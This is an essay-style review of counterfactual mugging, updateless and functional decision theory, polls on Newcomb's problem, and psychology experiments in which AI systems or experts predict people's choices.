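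Another commenter compares the game to a lottery. Suppose that while you were out, a neighbour spent $100 of his own money on a ticket for you, with an even chance of winning $10,000, and it lost. The commenter asks whether you should pay him back, and most of those who answered would. The comparison is loose because you will see your neighbour again and may want him to take such chances for you in future. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

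*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a card game that doesn't involve Omega. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may reveal it. Bob, who knows how she thinks, then states a probability p that her card is high, and she loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, Bob will say one half, and she will lose 25 cents each time. Hiding a low card is like paying Omega after tails, because she gives up 25 cents for the sake of a high card she didn't get. People who refuse to answer harmless questions, so that their silence won't give them away on other occasions, may be doing something similar.

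Supporters of paying also use a symmetrical version, sometimes called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 whatever the result, and an agent who always refuses gains nothing. However, this doesn't quite show that one should pay in Nesov's game. In the symmetrical version, paying after tails is evidence that you would also have paid after heads, and so that you are about to receive $10,000. An EDT agent could pay for that reason and still refuse in Nesov's game, where it has nothing to gain by paying.

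If Omega makes its prediction by running a simulation of you, you might be the simulation, in which case the real coin landed heads and paying will earn the real agent $10,000. Even CDT could then recommend paying. But, as in the two-box game, this argument works only if the simulation cares about the real agent. It also requires dropping the assumption that you know the coin landed tails.

### Why refuse?

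The simplest objection is that the payer never gets anything for the money. Nesov himself asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning, which rationalists regard as the test of a decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, one-boxers actually receive the million dollars. If Omega tossed a coin for each of a thousand people, those disposed to pay would average $4,950 and the rest would get nothing, so being disposed to pay does make people richer on average. But the people who get rich are those whose coin landed heads, and Omega asks for money only after tails.

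Commenters also invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. Being disposed to pay is better when

(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000

which means when p is below about 0.33. The usual reply is that you are facing Omega, so No-mega is irrelevant. That reply is awkward for a UDT agent, who is supposed to set its policy before it knows which of them it will meet. Its supporters can still say that Omega is much the likelier of the two in the situation that the problem describes.

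This illustrates a wider difficulty, which Demski (2024) explores in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. A UDT agent that paid the first time will pay forever, because it still acts on its original probability of one half for heads. By the hundredth week it has handed over $10,000. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, an agent that paid would instead expect to be $495,000 ahead by then.

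Demski adds that saying "UDT pays" assumes a lot about the agent's original beliefs. An agent might start out thinking it equally likely to be born on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence. On Earth, this agent will refuse to pay Omega in order to please lizards that don't exist. An agent needs to start with an open mind to learn which world it is in, but an open-minded UDT agent may keep acting for the sake of worlds it has long since ruled out.

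Demski considers having the agent eventually update on each fact, but slowly enough that it can still learn to pay when Omega tosses a new coin each time. An imagined critic in the essay objects that any agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replies that nobody has proved that UDT agents wouldn't rewrite themselves too. He doesn't claim to have found the right rule. *Embedded Agency* raises a related concern, that UDT makes sense only if an earlier self can foresee every situation the agent might face.

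### When the coin is a digit of pi

In a follow-up post later in 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with a fact of arithmetic. Omega asks you for $100 because the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, 8, is even. It would have paid you $10,000 if the digit had been odd, but only if you would pay when it was even. Someone who has never worked out the digit might think even and odd equally likely, so the calculation seems the same as before.

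But it is much less clear what Omega has to predict when a digit of pi replaces the coin. After a real coin lands heads, Omega can find out what you would do after tails by running your program with "tails" as the input. The 10,001st digit is 5, so if Omega asks about that one, it needs to know what you would do if 5 were even, or if pi were a different number. Nesov suggests that Omega should edit your program, replacing the part that works out whether the digit is odd with the answer "no", and see whether the edited program pays.

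A commenter answers that there is no objective fact about what you would do if the digit were even, so the result depends on how Omega makes the edit. What you would do if someone merely *told* you the digit was even is well defined, but if you would check for yourself, you would discover the lie. Participants in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) considered having Omega look for the shorter proof. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", Omega counts you as someone who pays. This has the same problem as FDT's counterpossibles. If there is a quick proof that the digit is odd, both statements may have short proofs that have nothing to do with how you would act.

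The 2012 post is about what UDT should recommend. If you now think that the millionth digit of pi is equally likely to be odd or even, you would want to program an AI to pay later, despite having seen a proof that the digit is even. By then the fact may be as obvious to the AI as 2 + 2 = 4, and it would be giving up money for the sake of a world that could never have existed. To keep paying, it would need a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it never revises as it calculates.

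One participant narrows the problem by pointing out that nobody would have made the commitment if the fact had been obvious from the start. An agent that already knows that 1 = 1 has no reason to commit to paying if 1 = 1. The answer then depends on how much the agent had worked out when it settled its policy, and UDT doesn't specify when that should be. The same gap caused trouble for the agent that could run its predictor's code. *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that an agent should still ignore what it has learned where doing so has only an upside, but that the policy of accepting a loss in one case for a gain in another, as in counterfactual mugging, "falls apart" when the uncertainty is logical.

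UDT gives a definite answer for a physical coin, and an agent could have good reason to adopt that answer in advance, but it is doubtful whether the question put to the agent has a definite meaning when a digit of pi replaces the coin.

### The four games compared

The table assumes standard prizes, a cheap coin in Death in Damascus, and a physical coin in counterfactual mugging. It also assumes that Newcomb's predictor and Death both predict by modelling the agent. FDT and UDT require this assumption, but EDT doesn't.

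| | Newcomb's problem | Death in Damascus with a coin | Coin-flip creation | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the coin decides | Nothing; the standard game has no coin | Which city the traveller goes to | The agent's choice and the contents of the box | Whether Omega asks for $100 or may pay $10,000 |
| When it lands | – | After Death has chosen a city | When Omega creates the agent | Before Omega speaks to the agent |
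| Is the agent modelled? | Yes | Yes, but Death can't foresee the toss | No | Yes, Omega predicts the answer after tails |
| CDT | Both boxes | Don't buy the coin | Both boxes | Refuse |
| EDT | One box | Buy the coin | One box | Refuse |
| FDT | One box | Buy the coin | Both boxes | Pay |
| UDT | One box | Buy the coin | Disputed | Pay |

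## Surveys and experiments in which the prediction is hidden

Each of the main theories gives a definite answer to Newcomb's problem, but people who know the theories well still disagree. In the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys, philosophers said whether they accepted or leaned towards taking one box or two. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the overall figures for 2020, and the forum post *2020 PhilPapers survey results* gives those for decision theorists. A LessWrong post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, collects the 2009 figures and the results of LessWrong's 2012 survey of its readers.

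| Group | Respondents | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, held another view or gave no answer. The percentages for the two years aren't directly comparable, because the 2009 figures include people who didn't know the problem, while the 2020 figures leave out 714 who skipped the question or didn't know the problem. Among philosophers who picked a side, about 60% favoured two boxes in 2009 and about 56% in 2020. Support for two boxes is stronger among decision theorists, at about 70% in 2009 and 78% in 2020. Studying decision theory may have persuaded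 them, or two-boxers may be more likely to study it.

On LessWrong, 90% of those who picked a side chose one box. The post considers whether these readers were hedging, since one-boxers win so much more that someone who gives the case for one-boxing only a modest chance of being right might still take one box. A follow-up poll was weak evidence against this, because 77% of respondents were at least 80% confident in one-boxing and a majority were at least 99% confident. The post also notes that nearly all of LessWrong's articles on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Commenters attributed much of the preference for one-boxing to Yudkowsky, and one added that readers who found his way of thinking natural were the ones who stayed.

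Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected every poll they could find for *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*. They found that groups other than philosophers were mostly closer to an even split but tended to prefer one box, and that the polls with the most respondents were the closest to even.

### How far the wording matters

Many people in these polls had already read arguments for one side or the other. Greene and colleagues wanted to know what people would choose without having read any, so in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* they asked American adults online to imagine a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine that has never been wrong in two million predictions has already predicted whether they will accept, and it has paid $1 million into their bank account only if it predicted they would refuse. Refusing the $1,000 is therefore one-boxing,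 and accepting it is two-boxing.

In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (85%) refused the money. In the second, only 31 of 92 (34%) did. Greene and colleagues had changed three things between the two:

- They added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about contestants before the show and bases its predictions on that.
- They asked four comprehension questions about the payoffs instead of two. The original two covered only cases where the machine is right, and the new ones covered cases where it is wrong.
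- They recruited participants through a different website.

They think the comprehension questions mattered most. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had also described the predictor as a computer program that used a database of existing data, and 26 of their 40 participants (65%) still took one box. In an even smaller study in 1979, 17 of 19 people took one box.

Greene and colleagues suggest that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and that asking about wrong predictions disrupts this habit. If so, most one-boxers are not following EDT. They act as if their choice could put the money in the account, in which case CDT would also recommend one-boxing. But Greene and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought determined whether the money was there. The extra questions may instead have made people doubt the machine, or led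 them through the comparison behind the dominance argument. Greene and colleagues also excluded about 71% of participants in each experiment for failing checks or comprehension questions, so the results describe a fairly select group.

A further question tested whether two-boxers think like causal theorists. Participants imagined waking up unable to remember what they had chosen, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. The philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT, would take the $1,000 but hope to learn that he had refused it, because people who refuse are nearly always rich. But 9 of the 15 two-boxers in the first experiment and 56 of the 61 in the second preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000.

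Some of them may have thought the question asked whether they stood by their choice. If they understood it correctly, they take both boxes for some reason other than Joyce's. Greene and colleagues tested one possible reason, that two-boxers care less about past events. They asked participants whether they would rather learn that a painful or pleasant episode was behind them or still to come, and found no difference between one-boxers and two-boxers.

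### What a hypothetical answer can show

Respondents to these surveys had nothing to win or lose, and it's often unclear which question they were answering. A philosopher who "accepts" two boxes may be reporting which act she thinks is rational, without predicting what she would do with a million dollars at stake. Others may doubt that the predictor is as accurate as the story says. Rose (2015) cites research suggesting that people don't regard human choices as fully determined by earlier events, and so don't think those choices are perfectly predictable. Someone who doubts the predictor may take both boxes without having any view about causal and evidential reasoning.

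A commenter on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* argues that most versions of the question amount to "do you think you can fool Omega?" The reply was that decision theorists understand that they can't fool it, yet favour taking two boxes more than any other group. This is a good answer for decision theorists, but it is little evidence about the general public.

The size of the prize matters too. One reader of the LessWrong post on theists and undergraduates would take one box because it seemed foolish to risk a million dollars for a thousand. Another reader asked the first what they would do if the opaque box held only $1,500 and Omega had been right 999 times in 1,000. The first reader chose both boxes and then changed their mind. With those prizes, EDT recommends one box if the predictor's accuracy is above about 83%, as it is here. With the usual prizes, many people may one-box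 simply because $1,000 seems too little to worry about.

People's answers to a hypothetical problem can show which option they find attractive when the problem is described in a particular way. But the 51-point difference between Greene and colleagues' two experiments suggests that such answers are poor evidence of a settled way of reasoning.

### A real dollar and a pretended prediction

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran the game with real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, that Box B contained the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone, and that nothing they did could now change what was in the box. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. In fact the AI made no predictions, and in the first study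 the program "predicted" one-boxing for everyone.

Naito and Shirado ran four preregistered studies with 1,305 people in total. In Study 1, a picture of a robot whose eyes followed the cursor represented the AI. The control group had the same boxes and payoffs, but a spinning wheel decided what was in Box B. In the AI group, 41 of 100 people took one box, compared with 26 of 100 in the control group.

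Study 2 had 601 participants in four groups. Before choosing, one group chatted with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot asked each participant about a recent expensive purchase, luck and regret, then described their personality and said it knew what they would do. A second group watched ten practice draws from a random generator. The other two groups went straight to the choice.

| | No interaction first | Interaction first |
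|---|---|---|
| Random generator | 15.3% took one box | 15.3% |
| AI system | 45.0% | 42.0% |

The chatbot had instructions to make people feel "Understood" and "Predicted", but talking to it made no significant difference, and describing the predictor as an AI was enough to produce the effect without a conversation.

Pooling both studies, Naito and Shirado found that the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. Between 15% and 26% of participants gave up the dollar even when a random device filled the box, and the AI raised that share by 15 percentage points in Study 1 and by 27 to 30 in Study 2. Their figure of over 40% for participants who treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour is therefore too high.

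Their estimate that one-boxing cut earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% assumes a predictor that ignores the player. Taking only Box B earns $3 instead of $4 if the AI always predicts one-boxing, and nothing instead of $1 if it always predicts two-boxing. About 43% of people took one box, so average earnings fall by 10.7% in the first case and 42.9% in the second. With a sufficiently accurate predictor, the one-boxers would have earned more.

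### Whether the one-boxers were reasoning evidentially

Naito and Shirado think that the AI leads people to reason evidentially instead of causally. They calculate that, with $1 certain and $3 at stake, evidential decision theory favours taking one box only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. In Study 2, after choosing but before seeing what was in Box B, participants estimated how often the predictor would match their choice in 100 attempts. On average, they estimated about 62% for the AI and 50% for the random generator.

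At 62%, an EDT agent should take both boxes:

V(one box) = 0.62 × $3 = $1.86

V(both boxes) = $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14

In both AI groups, one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, with no significant difference. If the average hid a large group who rated the AI well above two thirds, and those were the people taking one box, one-boxers should have given higher estimates than two-boxers.

A looser form of evidential reasoning fits the overall shares better. In this version, people tend to choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Under EDT, one-boxing with a random generator is worth $1 less than two-boxing, and 15.3% of people chose it. At 62% accuracy, it is worth only $0.28 less. If the log-odds of choosing an option are proportional to its advantage, about 38% should take one box, which is not far from the observed 42% and 45%. However,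 the same rule implies that someone who thinks the AI is 80% accurate should take one box about 80% of the time, and someone who thinks it is 50% accurate only 15% of the time. A relationship that strong would have made one-boxers' estimates of accuracy clearly higher than two-boxers'.

A flaw in the measurement weakens the case against the evidential explanation. Participants estimated how often the AI would match the choice they had *made*. EDT's recommendation also depends on how often it would have matched the other choice, because one-boxing is better only if the two accuracies add up to more than 1⅓. A two-boxer who thinks the AI predicts two-boxing for nearly everyone would report a high figure, and her choice would still be consistent with EDT. One-boxers and two-boxers could therefore give similar estimates while holding different beliefs. For the same reason, the reported 62% isn't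 quite the R in the formula, so it doesn't show that the one-boxers were following EDT either.

Naito and Shirado explain the similar estimates by what they call "internal coherence", the extent to which people expect to do what they anticipate doing. A player may believe that the AI foresaw what she was going to do and still treat her actual choice as a new one that the AI's forecast doesn't track. She will then take both boxes, however accurate she thinks the AI is. In their model, each participant reasons evidentially with probability q and causally otherwise. The best estimate of q was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random generator, but the model gives only an 82.6% probability that q was higher with the AI, which Naito and Shirado acknowledge is not decisive.

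The model's success is also less impressive than it might look. On one standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the mixture scores 713, purely evidential reasoning 716 and purely causal reasoning 729. But purely causal reasoners would take one box equally often whether an AI or a random generator had filled it, so the purely causal model was bound to fit badly once the groups differed. Naito and Shirado also estimated q from the same choices it is supposed to explain, and an independent measure would be more convincing.

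One participant reasoned much as an evidential theorist would, writing that if the AI was highly accurate, the way to earn the most was to commit fully to Box B. But three of the six one-boxers whom Naito and Shirado quote had tried to do the opposite of what they thought the AI would predict. One of them thought the AI would see him or her as risk-averse and predict both boxes, and so took only Box B. Someone who believes this should expect Box B to be empty, and under both CDT and EDT, they should take the dollar. These players had passed a comprehension check, but seem to have thought that surprising the AI would win them the prize.

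Six quotations can't show how common it was to misread the payoffs, but this mistake would lead people to one-box with an AI and not with a random generator, as evidential reasoning would. Naito and Shirado found that one-boxers scored higher on a test of AI literacy, which they take as evidence that a limited understanding of AI doesn't explain the one-boxing. That may be right, but someone can understand AI well and still misread the payoffs.

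### Human experts and repeated rounds

Each of the 303 people in Study 3 read three everyday versions of the problem. In one, a company has interviewed you and will make you an offer only if it predicted that you wouldn't interview elsewhere. Its decision is final, and you must decide whether to accept an equally attractive company's invitation to interview. In another, a phone company gives a discount to customers it predicts will use little data, and then offers everyone a free data coupon. In the third, a freelancing website gives priority for a well-paid task to people it predicts won't also apply for a badly paid one.

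Participants gave up the extra interview, coupon or task in 26.7% of cases when an AI made the prediction, 36.6% when human experts did, and 10.6% when there was no predictor. The effect is therefore not limited to AI. Naito and Shirado compare the AI's role to that of oracles and diviners.

These scenarios give people more reasons for their choice than the box problem does. One participant turned down the second interview so as not to "jeopardize" an offer from the first company, though that company had already decided. Another disliked the idea of working for a company that let an AI make such predictions, which is a reason to go to the other interview whatever CDT or EDT recommends. The control version of the interview story also mentions "this prediction" without describing one. The large difference between the conditions probably reflects a real effect, but the study can't separate evidential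 reasoning from a mistaken belief that the company's decision was still open.

In Study 4, which used the boxes again, another 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction and their winnings after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the others. About half of the players took one box in the first round. That share stayed roughly stable among players predicted to one-box, but fell to 30.6% by the fifth round among those predicted to two-box.

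Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% without any change in how it made predictions. A simpler account is that people learned from their winnings. Anyone who takes only Box B gets nothing if the AI always predicts two-boxing but $3 if it always predicts one-boxing, so they have more reason to switch in the first case.

Naito and Shirado emphasise that even after the AI had failed repeatedly, 30.6% of players still took one box, twice the 15.3% who did so with the random generator in Study 2. But the AI failed only with people who took one box, and was right every time for those who took both. By the fifth choice, players had also seen the results of only four rounds. And the comparison group had played only once, so nobody knows how many people would take one box after four rounds with a random generator.

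No theory easily explains why some players kept taking one box despite finding it empty. Their experience suggested that the AI would predict two-boxing whatever they did, in which case EDT and CDT both recommend taking the dollar. They may have thought the AI was bound to change its prediction eventually, or they may not have been thinking about it much.

### Magical thinking

Shafir and Tversky explained one-boxing differently, as "quasi-magical thinking". People who think this way don't believe that their choice affects what is already in the box, but they act as if it did. *Thinking through uncertainty* supports the idea with results from the prisoner's dilemma. Many participants competed when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to compete or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

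This violates the "sure-thing principle", which holds that if you would choose the same act whether or not something is true, you should choose it without knowing. Shafir and Tversky suggest that people facing uncertainty don't think through each possibility separately. In Newcomb's problem, someone might take both boxes if she knew the million was there, and also if she knew it wasn't, but take only one when she doesn't know.

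EDT can produce the same pattern, because an agent's choice is evidence about a similar player's choice only while the agent doesn't know what the other player chose. So we can't tell from this pattern whether people were confused or were treating their own choice as evidence about someone similar to them.

*Avoiding greedy behavior in situations of uncertainty* (Arad, 2014) provides clearer evidence of magical thinking, because its games contain no predictor or anything else that a choice could be evidence of. In one experiment, 49 people in London wrote an amount between £16 and £23 on a sticker, put it on one face of a die, and won that amount if that face came up. The chance of winning was the same for every amount, so the only sensible choice was £23, but 31% chose less.

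In a second experiment, 84 students in Tel Aviv chose an amount from 30 to 70 shekels, then drew one of five balls and won that amount if the ball matched it. Only 55% chose 70, and whether the experimenter could see their choice made no significant difference. Those who chose less agreed more with statements about "tempting fate", such as the idea that borrowing a shirt without permission makes one more likely to have a drink spilled on it. Arad concludes that some people fear that the universe will punish greed. In a third study, students thought that a gambler who had already won at cards was less likely to win $600 in a lottery than $400. They saw no such difference if she had lost at cards.

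Arad compares Newcomb's predictor to someone who punishes greedy choices. Her results suggest that people may have given up the dollar when a wheel or random generator had filled the box partly because taking both boxes felt greedy. An AI or a human expert who judges people's character might make that feeling stronger. Naito and Shirado didn't measure belief in tempting fate, so this remains a guess. Arad also mentions other reasons for choosing less than the maximum, including lucky numbers and a general liking for middle options, though the latter can't explain one-boxing because the boxes offer no middle option.

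### Choosing acts for the good news

In the smoking lesion, EDT seems to tell people to avoid an act only because it is a bad sign. Psychologists have tested whether people do this. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 students hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Between the two immersions, some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told that such people tolerate it less well. In both groups, tolerance changed in the direction associated with a long life.

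*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) reports that, to make the test convincing, the researchers ran the experiment at a medical facility and told students that it revealed an inborn heart condition. They also showed charts of how long people with each type of heart lived. Keeping an arm in the water could not change anyone's heart, and the paper describes the students as "cheating on their own diagnosis".

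In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Under one theory, students could imagine that by voting they would get like-minded people to vote too. Students given that theory were more likely to say they would vote, though a single vote had the same causal effect under both. This is close to the reasoning that leads an EDT agent to cooperate with someone similar.

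The cold-water results look like EDT in action, but Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's account of them points to an important difference. In their model, a person values an act for its ordinary effects and also for what it reveals about a hidden trait. Write x for the act, θ for the trait, u for the ordinary pleasure or pain of the act, and v(θ) for how good it would feel to discover that one has the trait. Then

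total value = u(x, θ) + λ × Σ v(θ) × P(θ | x)

where λ is the weight the person gives to good news. Suppose a student is 50% confident that his heart is healthy, and keeping his arm in the water a little longer would raise this to 70%. If knowing that his heart was healthy would be worth 10 units of relief, and λ is 1, the extra time is worth 2 units to him. He will stay in the water if the added pain costs less than that.

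The formula uses the same conditional probability as EDT, but the act does cause the relief. A student who wants to *feel* reassured can achieve that by keeping his arm in the water, so even CDT could recommend it. An EDT agent, however, wants the healthy heart itself. This explanation applies less well to one-boxing, because the player soon finds out what is in the box, and a few moments of hope are hardly worth giving up a dollar.

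People also seem to act for the sake of good news only if they can hide from themselves that they are doing so. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their pain tolerance to get favourable evidence about the future quality of their skin, but claimed the opposite when judging their own effort. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) reports four experiments in which people tracked dots on a screen after hearing that speed was a sign of above-average or below-average intelligence. They shifted their performance towards the flattering result only when the feedback on it was vague. Choosing one box is a deliberate act with a precise description, which leaves little room for this kind of self-deception.

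The philosopher Dilip Ninan, whose argument Greene and colleagues discuss, doubts that one-boxers have evidential intuitions at all, because people's intuitions change in medical cases with the same structure. Few people *say* that one should give up smoking merely to avoid a bad sign. But Quattrone and Tversky's students did something similar when their own health seemed to be at stake, so what people endorse in medical cases may be a poor guide to what they do.

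### Suspicion and risk

Ninan also points out that a one-boxer might be following CDT while giving some small probability to the idea that the choice affects what is in the box. She might suspect a trick, for example, with someone filling the box after she has chosen. If c is the probability that the contents will follow her choice in this way, CDT recommends one box when

c × M > K

where M is the uncertain prize and K the certain one. With the usual prizes, c needs to be only just above 1 in 1,000, so hardly any suspicion is required. This makes it difficult to infer much about anyone's decision theory from the hypothetical surveys. In Naito and Shirado's game, c has to be above one third. Some people who take part in online experiments may well be that suspicious, but the explanation is much less plausible for 40% of them.

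Willingness to take risks doesn't explain much by itself. Naito and Shirado found that one-boxers described themselves as more willing to take risks. But a player who takes only Box B gets $0 or $3, and one who takes both gets $1 or $4. The gap is $3 either way, so a gambler has no reason to prefer the lower pair. Also, when a random generator filled the box, the payoffs were the same but only 15.3% of people took one box. Willingness to take risks may still matter when the AI fills the box. Several players described taking both boxes as the safe option, and someone who believes that the AI rewards boldness might give up a guaranteed dollar more readily if she enjoys gambling.

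Evidential reasoning probably accounts for some of the one-boxing in Naito and Shirado's studies, since participants rated the AI as better than chance and at least one of them described the reasoning clearly. But magical thinking and misunderstanding could have produced similar rates of one-boxing, and we can't tell from the data how much each contributed. A further study could help by telling different groups that the AI is right 55%, 70% or 95% of the time, and asking everyone what they expect to find in the box after each choice. Evidential reasoners should switch from two-boxing to one-boxing as the accuracy passes two thirds, and the answers about the box would identify people who are trying to surprise the AI.

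### A predictor that could do the job

Experimenters could also replace the pretend AI with a real predictor. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, recorded how people moved a computer mouse while they read about the game and while they chose. They could predict 73% of decisions in advance from these movements. They also found signs of indecision in the movements, which they interpret as attraction to both options.

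If such a predictor were equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, it would satisfy EDT's condition even with Naito and Shirado's small stakes. Players who took only Box B would earn $2.19 on average, and those who took both would earn $1.81. But an overall accuracy of 73% doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for both groups, since a program can score well by always predicting the more common choice.

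To keep the player's deliberation from influencing the forecast, the experimenters would have to fill the box as soon as she had read the instructions and then give her time to reconsider. That would probably make the prediction less accurate, because some people would change their minds.

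## Experiments in which people see the prediction or try to defeat it

Naito and Shirado hid the AI's forecast until players had chosen. Other experimenters have shown people a forecast of their behaviour before they chose, or paid them to prove a forecast wrong. If no payoff depends on the forecast, neither CDT nor EDT gives people a reason to choose differently after seeing it, because they can ignore a wrong forecast and a correct one only describes what they were going to do.

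### Telling people how much they will give away

Gorny, Groos and Strobel's 2024 working paper, *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, tested this with the dictator game, in which one player divides money with a stranger who has no say. Each of the 754 British and American participants had 200 points, worth £2, and decided how many to send.

The forecasts came from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier dictator games. It used nine facts about a person, such as age, education, income and number of siblings, to predict whether they would send up to a quarter of their points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. A typical forecast was "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points."

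All participants heard about the program. One group then saw their forecasts and a control group did not. Participants in a third group saw their forecasts only if a "human expert" had approved the program. These experts were earlier participants who used AI at least weekly and had tried out the program. Two of the three had approved it and one had rejected it, so about two thirds of this group saw a forecast.

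| Group | Average share sent | Average distance from the predicted range |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, no forecast | 35.8% | −2.9 points |
| Saw the AI's forecast | 31.5% | −4.3 points |
| Saw it after an expert approved the program | 31.7% | −4.2 points |
| No forecast, because an expert rejected the program | 29.1% | −6.9 points |

The distance is zero for anyone who stayed within the predicted range and negative for anyone who sent less. People who saw the AI's forecast sent 4.4 percentage points less than the control group, a statistically significant drop of about 12%. But seeing a forecast did not significantly affect whether people left the predicted range. Overall, 294 of the 754 people (39%) left it.

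The clearest drop was among people who stayed within their range. They sent 46.8% on average in the control group and 41.4% if they had seen the AI's forecast. This comparison is weaker than the one between whole groups, because seeing the forecast may have influenced who stayed within the range. A forecast of "between a quarter and a half" is still correct after a drop of that size, but a forecaster who announced an exact figure would have had to look for a fixed point, meaning a figure that stays correct after people see it.

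Gorny and colleagues expected people to move away from the forecast because they like to think they have free will. Their model resembles the one Mijović-Prelec and Prelec used for self-deception. If x is the share sent and f the forecast, then

total value = u(x) − αx + v(P(free will | x, f))

where u(x) is the satisfaction of giving, αx is its cost, and v is the pleasure of believing that one is free. The further x is from f, the stronger the evidence of free will. Suppose that the forecast is exactly what someone would have sent anyway. Because that amount was already the best balance between satisfaction and cost, a small change costs almost nothing, and it makes the person feel freer. But this is equally true of sending a little more, so the model doesn't explain why people sent less.

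### Reactance

Psychologists call the urge to restore a freedom that seems lost or threatened "reactance", a term Jack Brehm introduced in 1966. Gorny and colleagues measured people's general tendency towards it with an eleven-item questionnaire after the game. Among those who scored above the median, people who saw the AI's forecast ended up 3.6 points further below their predicted range than people in the control group. Among everyone else, seeing the forecast had no significant effect on this distance.

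The group whose expert rejected the program makes this less convincing as evidence that some people defy forecasts. These people had no forecast to defy, yet they sent the least. Among those high in reactance, they ended up 6.5 points further below the predicted range than the control group. Gorny and colleagues suggest that they were reacting to the expert's decision because they saw it as unkind. If so, they reacted by sending less to a stranger who had nothing to do with the decision, and some of the drop in the other groups may also reflect annoyance at how the experimenters treated them.

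The program was also not very accurate. It was right 61.7% of the time in tests on past decisions, and always predicting the middle range would apparently have worked better, since roughly 70% of the data fell there. Participants heard only that the program improved on random guessing by 85.1%, which some may have mistaken for its accuracy. Gorny and colleagues think more accurate and more precise forecasts would have had a larger effect.

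An experiment by Hannah and co-authors (1975) supports Gorny and colleagues, who summarise it, on accuracy. Participants took a personality test and chose between pairs of card designs. The experimenters then told them that the test had predicted their next choices, and described its accuracy as low, medium or high. Participants told that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low. Greater stated accuracy seems to have strengthened the wish to prove the predictor wrong, whereas in Newcomb's problem greater accuracy strengthens the evidential argument for taking one box. However, the experimenters had deceived participants about the predictions, and everyone received the same payment, so nobody lost money by defying a prediction.

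People may also hear a forecast as an order. *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms on the Arousal of Psychological Reactance* (Eyres, 1974) describes an experiment in which schoolchildren ranked some toys and learned that they could choose one to keep. A week later, the experimenter told each child that, according to another child, "he has to choose" the toy that was his own favourite and couldn't choose any other. The child then ranked that toy lower. Some of Gorny and colleagues' participants may also have heard "You will send" as an order.

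But reactance is not very reliable. In one of Eyres's own experiments, a single threat to people's freedom made them conform. Expecting more threats only weakened this effect, to the point where Eyres could not distinguish it from ordinary variation in people's answers.

Much of the research on reactance concerns advice. Fitzsimons and Lehmann found in *Reactance to Recommendations* that unsolicited recommendations from experts sometimes led people to do the opposite. A forecast differs from advice in that it need not claim that an option is good. Gorny and colleagues asked people how much the forecast had felt like advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.4 among people who received it directly from the AI, and about 2.8 when an expert had approved the program.

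### Living up to a forecast

People conformed to forecasts in an experiment reported in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023). An investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them to a borrower, who would then receive 30 and could return any amount, including nothing. The borrower is in much the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker, because he gets nothing unless someone trusts him, and once he has the money, repaying only costs him.

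The participants, all borrowers, answered a questionnaire, and a machine-learning model used their answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, the amount at which investing becomes profitable. In the main condition, they knew that the investor would see this prediction before deciding. Each borrower stated how much they would repay under each prediction before learning which one the model had made. This let Bauer and Gill compare how the same person responded to a correct forecast and a false one. Borrowers shifted their repayments towards the forecast even when it was wrong.

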